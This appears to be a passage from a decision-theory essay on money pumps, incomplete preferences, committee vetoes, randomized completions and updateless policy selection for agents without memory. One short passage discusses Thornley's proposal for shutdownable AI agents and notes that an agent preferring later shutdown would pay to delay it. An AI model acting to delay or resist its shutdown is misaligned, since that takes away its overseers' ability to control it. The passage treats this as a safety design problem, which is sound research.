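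The rule blocks money pumps for any agent whose strict preferences contain no cycles. A position is an item together with an amount of cash. A pump is a series of accepted trades that returns the agent to an item it held earlier, but with less cash. In each trade, the agent strictly preferred its new position to the one before. It also strictly prefers the first position to the last, since both contain the same item and the first has more cash. The positions therefore form a cycle of strict preferences, which such an agent doesn't have. The proof works for any order of offers, and it doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that the agent can foresee anything.

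Under the inertia rule, the agent loses nothing to Chang's pump, however often the exploiter repeats the offers. Kaivanto describes a longer pump, devised by the philosopher Martin Peterson, in which an agent swaps A+ for B, swaps B for A and then pays a little to trade A for A+. An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses the first two swaps. If it starts with A, it pays once for A+ and makes no further trades.

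The condition applies to positions, including cash, and not just to items. The agent in the earlier example ranked C above B and B above A, with no cycle among the items, yet an exploiter could take $3 from it on each trip. Its preferences over positions did form a cycle. It preferred C and $5 to A and $10, B and $6 to C and $5, and A and $7 to B and $6, but it also preferred A and $10 to A and $7.

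If strict preferences are also transitive, the agent prefers what it holds to everything it held before, because every trade was a strict improvement. Suppose it turned down an option z while it held x, and now holds y. Then y is either x itself or something it prefers to x. If it preferred z to y, it would also have preferred z to x and accepted the trade. The agent therefore never ends up with anything strictly worse than an option it turned down, as the Caprice Rule requires, and it doesn't need to remember those options.

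It also no longer matters that an agent holding B can't tell whether it gave up A or A minus $10. Under the inertia rule, it gives up A for B only if it prefers B to A. In that case, it also prefers B to A minus $5, so if it is offered A minus $5 for B, it is right to refuse however it got B.

### Cycles of strict preference

The rule does not protect an agent whose strict preferences form a cycle. In the three-item loop, each trade is a strict improvement over the agent's previous position, so the agent accepts all three. It ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, which is Gustafsson's general charge against cyclic preferences.

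Under the inertia rule, the agent swaps when its preferences require it but not when they merely allow it. It is therefore immune to non-forcing pumps but vulnerable to the forcing pumps that work on short-sighted traders.

One solution is to change how the agent forms its preferences. The earlier agent that compared three items on three criteria got its cycle from majority voting. If it required unanimity instead, one criterion would block each of the three swaps: the third ranks A over B, the second ranks B over C, and the first ranks C over A. The agent would then have three preference gaps instead of a cycle, and the inertia rule would protect it. If each criterion ranks items consistently, requiring unanimity never produces a cycle, because no swap can lower the score on any criterion. The drawback is that the agent would never swap these items for one another, even when two of the three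 criteria favored it. In Rabinowicz's version with a hundred criteria, one criterion could block a swap that the other ninety-nine favor.

It may also be wrong to describe the agent's preferences as cyclic. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels hold that "better than" isn't transitive, so B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, proposes that some of the options in such cases are incommensurate in value, and that keeping the status quo is a reasonable way to avoid bad choices among them. For a stateless agent, replacing one strict preference in the loop with such a gap is enough to stop the pump. If the gap is between C and A, the agent pays $2 to get from A to C and then stays there.

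### Petersen's Proposition 1

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a formal result about short-sighted agents. Proposition 1 is that an agent can't fall victim to a forcing money pump if three conditions hold:

- its preferences are Suzumura consistent;
- it chooses by a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed, called strong maximality;
- it acts under certainty, so that chance plays no part in what its choices lead to.

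Strong maximality removes every option that the agent ranks strictly below another available option, and then every option that the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed. If Bradley's teacher has to pick one of the three students, the rule first removes Bob, because Ann ranks above Bob, and then Carol, because Carol ranks equal with Bob. When a stateless agent faces a single offer, it has only two options, and strong maximality means not choosing the worse one.

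In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences permit only one choice at every step, so each step involves a strict preference. If the agent ended with a loss, its preferences would form a cycle containing strict preferences, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Petersen points out that the proof doesn't rely on foresight. But Proposition 1 doesn't cover non-forcing pumps such as Chang's. The inertia rule covers those pumps by specifying what the agent does when its preferences permit more than one choice.

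In a looser variant of the rule, the agent accepts anything at least as good as what it has. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies choice by this standard, comparing the chosen option to a reference option such as the status quo. Wentworth's committee also follows this variant, because members veto only changes that make them worse off. An agent using it makes free swaps between options it finds equally good, and is safe from money pumps if its preferences over positions are Suzumura consistent.

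Trading only for a strict improvement can fail when an agent's strict preferences contain a cycle, as the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar shows. Under a looser rule that also allows trades between options the drinker is indifferent between, the drinker swaps three lumps for two and two for one at no charge, then pays to get back to three. Under the strict rule, the drinker refuses the free swaps. But if a cent is enough to make the drinker accept one lump less, a dealer can spend two cents to bring the drinker down to one lump, then charge ten cents to restore the other two. The drinker's strict preferences over sugar and cash together then contain a cycle.

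### The gain the agent never collects

The drawback of the inertia rule is clearest in the single-sweetening case. The agent holds A, which it can swap for B, and it could then swap B for A+. It strictly prefers A+ to A but has preferential gaps between A and B and between B and A+. Under the inertia rule, it refuses B and so never gets the chance to trade for A+. Because it is stateless, it refuses B every time it is offered and keeps A forever.

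The agent with the Fabergé egg would swap it for the wedding album only if it also got $50, and it would require the same to swap the album for the egg. One dealer will exchange the egg for the album at no charge, and another will give the egg and $20 for the album. The agent could make both swaps and end up with the egg and $20, but it refuses the first, and it would refuse the second if it had the album. If the second dealer offered the egg and $1,000, an agent with the album would accept, but the agent with the egg would still refuse the first swap. So there is no limit to how much the rule can make the agent forgo. If a single dealer combined the two swaps and offered $20 for nothing, the agent would accept.

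A generous dealer could also run a money pump backward by adding $49 to every swap between the egg and the album. An agent that accepted would earn $98 per round trip, the same amount it could lose to a dealer who charged $49 each way. The inertia rule blocks both. Whether the rule helps depends on who makes the offers. It clearly helps against dealers who look for weaknesses. If generous and exploitative dealers were equally common and changed the price by the same amount, an agent that flipped a coin would break even on average, and the rule would only protect it from variation in its gains and losses. If most dealers were generous, the rule would make the agent miss out on money it could easily have had.

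Petersen partly excuses an agent in this position. If it doesn't know that B leads to A+, it misses A+ because of its ignorance, not because of the gaps in its preferences. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B might also keep A and regret it later. This is a fair defense of incomplete preferences, but it doesn't help much in choosing a rule. An indifferent agent under the looser variant would accept B and then A+, while an agent with a gap would refuse B under either variant. A designer may also know which swaps dealers tend to offer, even though the agent doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps would do better to commit in advance to certain trades.

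A smaller difficulty arises when the agent gets several offers at once. Suppose it has a plain cheese pizza and strictly prefers a pepperoni pizza to its own, even one with a slice missing. If it is offered both a whole pepperoni pizza and one with a slice missing, the inertia rule alone permits it to take the smaller one. The designer has to add a rule that the agent never picks an option when it strictly prefers another available one. When pepperoni and mushroom are offered one at a time, the agent takes whichever comes first and refuses the other, so the order determines which it gets. Either way, it ends up with something it prefers to plain cheese.

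### Whoever has it keeps it

What the agent starts with matters even more than the order of the offers. Suppose two agents have the same preferences about the egg and the album, but one starts with the egg and the other with the album. They never swap, even if a third party offers each of them $49 to do so.

Agents with different preferences may also fail to trade. Suppose the owner of the rain ticket puts the chance of rain between 40 and 60 percent, and another agent puts it between 55 and 75. The owner wants more than $60, and the other agent will pay less than $55, so they don't trade. They also wouldn't trade if the second agent owned the ticket, because it would want more than $75 and the first would pay less than $40. They trade only when the buyer's lowest estimate is higher than the owner's highest.

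Mandler finds the same pattern in public policy. People consistently say that a little more pollution would do much more harm than a little less would do good. A wide range of pollution levels therefore passes a cost-benefit test, and officials have little reason to move from one to another. Mandler also expects prices to be less stable when people are slow to substitute one good for another, so that a small cut in the electricity supply can make electricity prices jump.

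Experiments on the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them, suggest that people follow something like the inertia rule. Experimenters give each person one of two items at random and allow them to swap. About half should get the item they like less and want to trade. *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Incomparability?* puts the share who trade at around 10 percent and suggests that many people can't fully compare the items. If everyone followed the inertia rule, 10 percent trading would mean that about 20 percent strictly preferred one item, half of whom got the other one, and that the remaining 80 percent had no strict preference. Attachment, salience and the social meaning of a gift could also keep people from trading, so the low rate doesn't prove that they follow the rule.

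### Rational arbitrariness

*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) divides the theory of rational choice into two parts. Preference theory covers how people should evaluate their options, and implementation theory covers how they should act on those evaluations, including when the evaluations don't settle what to do. The article suggests that the endowment effect, status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect may result from sensible policies for acting on incomplete preferences. Psychologists have usually attributed the endowment effect to loss aversion, meaning that people give losses more weight than equal gains when they evaluate their options. On the article's account, people evaluate the options normally and then act conservatively.

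The article's supplement reports a study designed to look for endowment-like effects with and without endowments. It adapts a task from Bonini and colleagues (1999), who asked Italian participants for the smallest height that makes a man tall and found gaps in what people will assert about vague words. Loss aversion can't explain a gap between two answers when nobody owns anything, so such a gap would support the idea that people hold back when a question has no clear answer.

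This defense of the inertia rule is only partly successful. Keeping A in the single-sweetening case is reasonable in the sense that it goes against none of the agent's preferences at the moment of choice. The agent also ends up no worse off than it started. But it still ends up with A when it could have had A+ after two free swaps, and that result is no better just because each refusal was sensible.

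The article also defends a second policy, which it calls coherently arbitrary. Where its preferences give no answer, the agent picks one arbitrarily and then sticks to it. For the egg and the album, it could pick any price difference of less than $50. If it decides that the album is worth $10 more than the egg, it takes the album for free, then exchanges it for the egg and $20. If it decides on $30 more, it takes the album and keeps it, which is fine because it has no preference between the album and the egg with $20. But if it decides that the album is worth $30 less than the egg, it refuses the first swap and misses the $20, just as it would under the inertia rule.

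## Settling undecided comparisons in advance

The agent with the Fabergé egg can decide once that the album is worth $10 more and act on that figure every time. A designer can likewise settle every comparison that the agent's preferences leave open by choosing a completion before trading starts. A completion is a full ranking of positions, including cash, that keeps all of the agent's existing strict preferences. The agent then accepts a trade when the new position ranks at least as high as its current one.

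Nobody can money-pump such an agent, because it never accepts a trade that moves it down the ranking, and going back to an earlier item with less cash would move it down. The same argument applies to an agent whose ceilings fit a score function.

Like an agent with transitive preferences under the inertia rule, an agent that settles undecided comparisons in advance never ends up with anything strictly worse than an option it turned down, because whatever it holds later still ranks above that option.

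Cyclic preferences have no completion, since no ranking can put B above A, C above B and A above C. The designer of an agent with these preferences has to drop one of the three first. If an agent has undecided comparisons but no cycle, the hard part is deciding which way to settle them.

### Two people and a pizza

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that there is nothing wrong with a committee whose members can veto changes, even though no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They credit the objection to Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells some of the conversations behind it.

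In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. The table gives the utility each gets from each kind.

| Person | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David change pizzas only when both prefer the new one. John therefore blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but these vetoes prevent them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

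So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether David should sign depends on the offers. If people offer pepperoni for anchovy much more often than anchovy for mushroom, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When John and David sign, they draw random numbers to decide whether John gives up one veto and whether David gives up the other. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

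In the example, John and David get three offers, each for a randomly chosen pizza. Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table gives the chances, out of 64, of ending with each pizza, and each person's average utility multiplied by 64.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
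| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 207 | 207 |
| Both give up a veto | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 208 | 214 |
| John gives one up, David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 210 | 210 |

The plain contract helps John much more than David. The randomized contract leaves the chance of anchovy at 9 in 64 and moves 3 chances in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni, a change both of them like. The gain is small because the committee usually gets sausage anyway.

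### The argument, premise by premise

Wentworth and Lorell present their general argument as a sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. It runs as follows.

1. A system has finitely many possible states. It is in one of them at any time, gets offers to move to others, and accepts an offer only if it prefers the new state.
2. It prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call this "strong incompleteness". It is a preferential gap, and in the pizza example A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.
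3. Before trading starts, the system can adopt a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes it end in C more often, raising q makes it end there less often, and both effects are continuous.
4. Some choice of p and q therefore leaves C exactly as likely as before. If C becomes rarer when both are 1, the system keeps p at 1 and lowers q until the chance of C is back where it was. If C becomes more common, it keeps q at 1 and lowers p.
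5. The only remaining effect is to move probability from A to B, which the system prefers. A strongly incomplete system can therefore improve its prospects, by its own lights, by committing in advance.
6. A system with no strong incompleteness acts on a utility function. Its states fall into groups with no preferences inside them, and if it prefers one state in a group to one state in another group, it prefers every state in the first group to every state in the other.

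They conclude that a system that passes up no such improvement maximizes utility.

Premise 4 can yield nothing when the system never reaches C under its original rule. For example, an agent that holds the egg and follows the inertia rule always refuses the album, so its chance of ending up with the album is zero. If it commits to taking the album, and there is any chance that the dealer with the egg and $20 never turns up, that chance rises above zero, and no choice of q brings it back to zero. Only p = 0 keeps it at zero, and then nothing changes. Wentworth and Lorell concede in the comments that their argument doesn't handle states with a probability of zero.

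A designer can still work out when the commitment is worth making. The agent's preferences allow the album to be worth anything from $50 less than the egg to $50 more. If the second dealer turns up with probability r, taking the album gains $20 with probability r and, in the worst case, loses $50 with probability 1 − r. The worst-case average is positive when r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Above that figure, the commitment beats keeping the egg on every valuation the agent's preferences allow, while below it those preferences leave the choice to commit undecided.

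### What the designer has to know about the offers

In the pizza example, every offer is to swap whatever the committee has for a particular pizza. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the situation changes when offers name both pizzas, such as anchovy for mushroom. If many vegetarians would swap their sausage pizza for a mushroom one, a mushroom pizza is worth having even though neither John nor David much likes it. Its value falls as time runs out, because the committee is less likely to meet a vegetarian. A stateless agent that can't see a clock has to rank a mushroom pizza the same on the first offer and the last.

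Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that, oddly, the committee members in their setup look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This arrangement is natural for a stateless agent, because a designer looks ahead and the agent trades. They mention the case of a designer, along with evolution and the training of a machine-learning model.

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the result holds only if trades are reversible and the system gets several chances to make them. The commenter gives the example of two people who each prefer to live. Neither would swap "I live and you die" for the reverse, and a contract that lets one of them die now in the hope of a better swap later makes no sense, because death is irreversible. Another commenter replies that irreversibility matters only because it makes the probability of some later offer zero. A further reply accepts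 this and adds that the system is then merely indifferent between its old preferences and the completed ones.

Irreversibility matters less for an agent that only swaps goods. If it follows a completion of its preferences, it never ends up with something strictly worse than what it started with, even if the second offer never comes. It may start with the egg and end up with the album, but its preferences don't rank the album below the egg. Giving up something irreplaceable is equally safe only if the agent's preferences really do leave the comparison open.

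Other commenters doubt that the members would ever agree. Contracts cost money to write, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics shows that bargainers with private information can't always reach deals that would benefit both. A single designer who writes the ranking avoids the bargaining but still needs a forecast of the offers, because the right p and q depend on it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David share a forecast, and say that people with different forecasts might not find any probabilities that both would accept.

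### Thornley's two pumps

Thornley, whose proposal for AI agents that accept being shut down relies on preferential gaps, replied in the comments with two cases. In the A+ pump, an agent chooses between A and B, and if it takes B, it can then swap it for A+. The B+ pump starts with the same choice, but the agent can swap A for B+ if it takes A. The agent doesn't look ahead, so it can't tell which pump it is in.

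Suppose it chooses A with probability p. It does worse than it could have done when it picks A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump. If the two pumps are equally likely, the chance of this is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Committing the agent to A or to B changes only p, so it doesn't help. If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, the chance is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). The designer can then reduce it by committing the agent to B, but only to 0.4. Getting it lower requires an agent that sees what is coming, and Thornley says that such an agent can follow the Caprice Rule and keep its gaps.

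Thornley takes this to show that a designer gains from completing the agent's preferences only when some pumps are likelier than others. The arithmetic is right, but it measures only how often the agent misses a sure improvement. If an agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, and faces the two pumps equally often, it ends up with A three times in eight, B three times in eight, and A+ and B+ once in eight each. If the designer instead tosses one coin to decide whether A ranks above B, and ranks A+ and B+ above both, the agent ends up with each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. It still misses a sure improvement half the time, but an eighth of the probability has moved from A to A+ and another eighth from B to B+. So in this case Wentworth and Lorell's claim holds, and Thornley's figure of 0.5 is also correct.

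The figure of 0.5 also depends on the agent choosing A with the same probability in both pumps, which may not hold under the inertia rule. Suppose holders of A always meet the dealer who offers B and then A+, and holders of B always meet the dealer who offers A and then B+. The inertia rule makes the agent keep what it has, so it misses the improvement every time. If the designer ranks the options A+, B, A, the agent gets A+ whenever it starts with A and misses the improvement only when it starts with B. The chance of missing the improvement falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent gives up nothing in exchange.

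Thornley's second objection is that avoiding missed improvements isn't always the right aim. Suppose an agent that trades A for A− has a 60 percent chance of being able to swap A− for A+, and otherwise has to keep A−. Always taking A− gives the agent a 40 percent chance of missing out, against 60 percent if it always keeps A. But if A+ is worth $1 more than A, and A− is worth $100 less, always taking A− loses $39.40 on average. The agent in this case has complete preferences, so Thornley suspects the lesson of *Why Not Subagents?* is about the value of commitments for agents that don't look ahead, and has little to do with incompleteness.

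That reading of the argument seems right to me, and it makes the argument more useful for stateless agents than for the agents Thornley cares about.

Thornley asks whether capable agents will be driven to complete their own preferences, and an agent that never notices what it missed has no reason to do so. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen also denies that gaps in an agent's preferences make it play dominated strategies. But a designer who can see the likely offers when the agent can't may well want to fill those gaps.

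The designer may also have reasons to leave comparisons undecided. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between shutting down now and shutting down later. Completing its preferences would mean ranking the two, and an agent that ranked later shutdown higher would give up something to delay it.

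### A contract that helps some of the time

Another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* asks what happens when people who sign a randomized contract get only one chance to trade. Suppose offers of anchovy for mushroom arrive once on average, and offers of pepperoni for anchovy three times. To make the two trades equally frequent on average, John always gives up the veto on the first, and David gives up the veto on the second with probability 1/3. If one offer of each kind then arrives, in that order, the committee gets from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Otherwise it misses a gain it could have had for certain, and John is stuck with anchovy, which John likes less than mushroom.

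According to the reply in the thread, the contract was never meant to be the best one. Wentworth and Lorell need only one contract that improves on having none, since that shows the original preferences miss an available gain. This saves the argument against gaps, but it gives little guidance to a designer who has to write a rule. If the designer is confident that both offers will come, the better rule is to drop both vetoes.

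### One toss or many

John and David draw their random numbers once, when they sign. This timing matters a lot if the ranking determines what the agent pays for.

In the gap pump, the exploiter offers to swap A for B at no charge and charges one dollar to swap back. An agent that decides each offer by tossing a fair coin loses about $100 over 400 offers, as before, because every second acceptance costs it a dollar. The number of acceptances has a standard deviation of 10, so the loss will nearly always be between $90 and $110.

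Now suppose the designer tosses the coin once and writes the result into the rule. If it lands heads, B ranks above A, and the agent takes B for free but never pays to go back. If it lands tails, A ranks above B by at least a dollar, and the agent pays a dollar to go from B to A but never trades A for B. Either way, the agent pays at most one dollar in total, and only if it starts with B.

The single toss has to choose a whole ranking. If a designer instead tosses one coin for the swap from A to B and another for the swap from B to A, and writes both results into the rule, both coins will come up "accept" one time in four. The exploiter then takes a dollar on every second offer.

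| How the agent settles the gap | Loss over 400 offers, starting with A |
|---|---|
| A new toss at every offer | About $100 |
| One toss for each swap, kept for good | $200 with probability 1/4, otherwise nothing |
| One toss between the two rankings, kept for good | Nothing |

*Randomization vs. Selection* reaches the same conclusion about repeated tosses. Systematically randomizing between options that the agent can't compare can lead to a money pump, while deliberately selecting one avoids it. Randomizing between options that the agent finds equally good costs nothing, because any charge makes one option worse than the other.

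The earlier score-function test extends to agents that randomize. An exploiter who can repeat an offer for free needs only some chance of acceptance, so an agent that redraws its price ceilings at every offer is as exposed in the long run as one that always uses the highest ceilings it might draw. The agent is safe if those highest ceilings pass the test. David could randomize again at every offer, with a 2/3 chance of giving up a veto each time, and this would do no harm because every change the committee might accept still moves up the same ranking.

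An agent loses more money by redrawing a price than by redrawing a choice between two fixed answers. Suppose the agent with the egg picks a new value for the album at every offer, anywhere from $50 less than the egg to $50 more, with all values equally likely. If an exploiter charges $25 for each swap, in either direction, the agent accepts a quarter of the offers and pays an average of $6.25 per offer, or $625 over a hundred offers. If the agent draws the value once and keeps it, the exploiter can sell it at most one swap, for at most $50.

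### Mixed and behavioral strategies

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one plan before the game begins. With a behavioral strategy, the player randomizes at each decision as it comes up. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) gives the classic result, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A game has perfect recall, meaning that players remember what they knew and did, if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioral strategy that gives the same probability of reaching each point in the game.

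A stateless agent has no such recall. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a decision maker absentminded if it can't tell apart two moments on the same path, and a stateless agent on its second trip around a pump fits that description. For such cases they define a behavioral strategy as a random device that the player activates again at every visit, which describes the agent that tosses a new coin at every offer. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines a behavioral strategy as a mixed strategy whose choices in different situations are independent of one another. In the gap pump, that describes the agent that tosses once for each swap and keeps the result. The two definitions give the same behavior without absentmindedness, but in the gap pump they lead to different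 losses. Neither is safe, because safety requires the answers to the two offers to depend on each other.

Repeated tosses aren't always worse for an agent without memory. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver who has to leave a highway at the second exit and can't tell the exits apart. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver with a fixed plan gets 0 or 1, so tossing a coin at the outset to choose between the two plans gives at most 1. But a driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit gets 1.25 on average, and one who drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit gets 4/3, the highest possible average. Randomizing at each exit helps because the driver needs to do different things at two places that look the same.

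Randomizing can also help the most limited stateless agent in trading, which sees only the offer. Suppose it holds A, B is worth $3 more to it than A, and it will get the offer "B, for one dollar and whatever you have now" exactly twice. Refusing both times gains nothing, and accepting both times gains $1, since the agent pays twice for one improvement. If it accepts each offer with probability 2/3, it gets B eight times in nine and pays $1.33 on average, which leaves it $1.33 ahead. With a hundred offers, accepting with the same probability costs it about $67 on average for an improvement worth $3. An agent that sees what it holds doesn't need to randomize, because it can accept while it has A and refuse once it has B.

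The two kinds of strategy are also equivalent when nothing carries over from one round to the next. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows this for repeated games between agents with no memory. But in a money pump, the agent's holding carries over, and the exploiter chooses each offer based on it.

### Keeping the toss without a memory

Researchers on imperfect recall object that even a single coin toss implicitly relies on memory. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) argues that mixed strategies require players to coordinate their actions across situations, which assumes memory. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) leaves them out for the same reason. The objection is fair for a player who tosses a coin at the start and has to recall the result later, but it doesn't apply when the designer tosses the coin and writes down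 only the rule it selects. The agent then follows a fixed, deterministic rule that contains nothing about past offers or trades.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe an interpretation from Isbell in 1957 that fits this well. The decision maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and act at different times, and a strategy is the set of instructions it gives them. Head office can toss a coin once and send everyone the same instructions. The clerk who handles the second offer can then follow them without knowing what the first clerk did.

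They also prove that a designer who maximizes expected utility never needs the toss and can pick a single ranking, since no mixture of plans has higher expected utility than the best plan in it. The toss is useful in the pizza example because John and David disagree, and a lottery over rankings can benefit both when a single ranking would benefit mostly one of them.

If the agent is a computer program, a fixed seed can replace the written instruction. A seed is the starting number for a program that generates random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The agent can therefore recompute the same ranking from the seed at every offer.

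If the program uses the seed to draw a separate answer for each pair of items, the answers may form a cycle. With three items and a gap between each pair, a fair draw for each pair produces a cycle one time in four. With four items the chance is 62.5 percent, and with ten items a cycle is almost certain. The program should instead draw a score for each item and compare the scores, while making sure that they respect the agent's existing strict preferences.

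A committee can settle its undecided comparisons with one random number w between 0 and 1. Each pizza's score is w times David's utility plus (1 − w) times John's. A weighted average can't reverse a preference that both of them share, so pepperoni always ranks above mushroom. Anchovy scores 1 + 2w, mushroom 2 − w and pepperoni 3 − w. If w is below 1/3, anchovy ranks below mushroom. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the ranking is the one in John and David's contract, and above 2/3 anchovy ranks above pepperoni. Nobody can pump the committee at any value of w, as long as it keeps using the same value.

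A program that draws a new seed each time it restarts loses this protection. In the gap pump, it again loses about a dollar for every four draws, although an exploiter now has to wait for restarts.

Several copies of one agent also need the same seed. Suppose one copy holds the egg and values the album at $30 more, while another holds the album and values the egg at $30 more. A dealer with an album can trade it to the first copy for the egg and $30, then trade the egg to the second copy for its album and another $30. Each trade is acceptable under that copy's ranking, and the dealer has an album again. The owner of the two copies still has one egg and one album, but is $60 poorer.

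## Choosing the whole policy before any offer arrives

An agent that recomputes its ranking from a fixed seed at every offer doesn't have to remember the ranking. It can recompute a whole trading plan in the same way. At each offer, it works out which plan would have been best before any offer arrived, then follows that plan for the current offer. This is updateless policy selection. A policy specifies what the agent would do in response to each possible observation. For a stateless agent, policies are acceptance rules.

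Updateless policy selection compares all rules by how well they would do against the offers the agent expects, and it sometimes chooses a rule that an exploiter can pump. A designer who instead settles undecided comparisons with a ranking considers only rules that no exploiter can pump.

### Wei Dai's program

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai treats the decision maker as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input string and returns an answer. For each possible answer, the program works out what would happen if it gave that answer to that input, including the effects on everything that depends on its answers, such as other people's predictions of them. It judges every answer by its initial beliefs, so possibilities that the input rules out keep their original probabilities.

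Dai applies this to a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the program for $100. On tails, it pays the program $10,000, but only if it predicts that the program would have paid on heads. If the program starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Dai's program pays even after the coin lands heads, when the $10,000 is out of reach, because it compares the two policies as they stood before the toss. The predictor doesn't have to be very good, since paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

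The program still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws the balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls, and before each draw the program states the probability of red. Its score is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the colors that came up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, as an ordinary reasoner would, and it scores about −7.98 over the ten draws. This policy needs the list of earlier draws in its input. A stateless program that sees only the request for a prediction can do no better than to answer 50 percent every time, which scores −10. Both programs are updateless, but the stateless one has fewer policies to choose from.

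Dai's first version of updateless decision theory considered one input at a time, and Dai later noticed that such a program can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone shows the program the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the program considers only the result it sees and expects to take $10 in the other case, it takes $10 here too, but if it chooses its answers to both results together, it takes $20.

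The agent with the Fabergé egg can make the same mistake when one dealer offers the album for the egg and a second offers the egg and $20 for the album. If the agent expects to refuse the second dealer, accepting the album gets it nothing it prefers to the egg. If it expects to refuse the album, its answer to the second dealer makes no difference. Each refusal looks fine on its own, although accepting both offers would leave the agent with the egg and $20.

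The corrected version evaluates whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible histories E, M(f,E) is the probability of that history if the program follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The program finds the policy with the highest total and then looks up what it prescribes for the input at hand. No input enters the formula, so the calculation comes out the same whenever the program does it.

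### Remembering a plan and working it out again

Resolute choice also means judging a plan as a whole. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post defending the axiom, credits the theory to Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. McClennen's agent surveys the whole decision tree, adopts the best plan and follows it without reconsidering, so it has to know at every step what it resolved to do.

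A stateless agent can't be resolute in this sense, because it doesn't know that it ever adopted a plan. An updateless agent doesn't need this knowledge, because it follows the policy that is best given its starting beliefs, and it can work out that policy again at any time. McAllister notes that a program that remembers the best policy can skip further calculations, but remembering only saves work. The two approaches also differ for agents with perfect memories. Someone who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads has no earlier plan to stick to, so being resolute doesn't require them to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays because it would have planned to.

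Working out the plan afresh is safe only if the agent gets the same plan every time, which requires starting from the same beliefs. Suppose an agent holds the egg and forecasts that collectors will soon pay $30 more for albums than for eggs, so its best policy is to pay up to $30 for the album. After it buys the album, its designer retrains it overnight on newer data, and the forecast reverses. The best policy is now to pay up to $30 to get the egg back, so a dealer who trades with the agent on both days can collect $60. If the first forecast was wrong, the agent may have lost the money by correcting a mistake, but if its forecasts keep reversing, the dealer can collect each time. News that reaches the agent as part of an offer doesn't cause this problem, because a policy can specify in advance how to respond to it.

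The agent also has to break ties the same way every time. In Chang's pump, the gap between A and B makes two policies equally acceptable:

- Refuse B when holding A, and accept A− when holding B.
- Accept B when holding A, and refuse A− when holding B.

The policy that keeps A also includes a foolish instruction to trade B for A−, but the instruction does no harm because an agent following that policy never holds B. Now suppose the agent recomputes at each offer and picks either policy at random. When the exploiter offers B, the agent may pick the policy that takes B, and when the exploiter offers A−, it may pick the policy that keeps A. It then follows the foolish instruction and ends up with A−, although at each offer it acted on a policy that no other policy beats. The agent can prevent this by breaking ties in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, or by using a fixed random seed.

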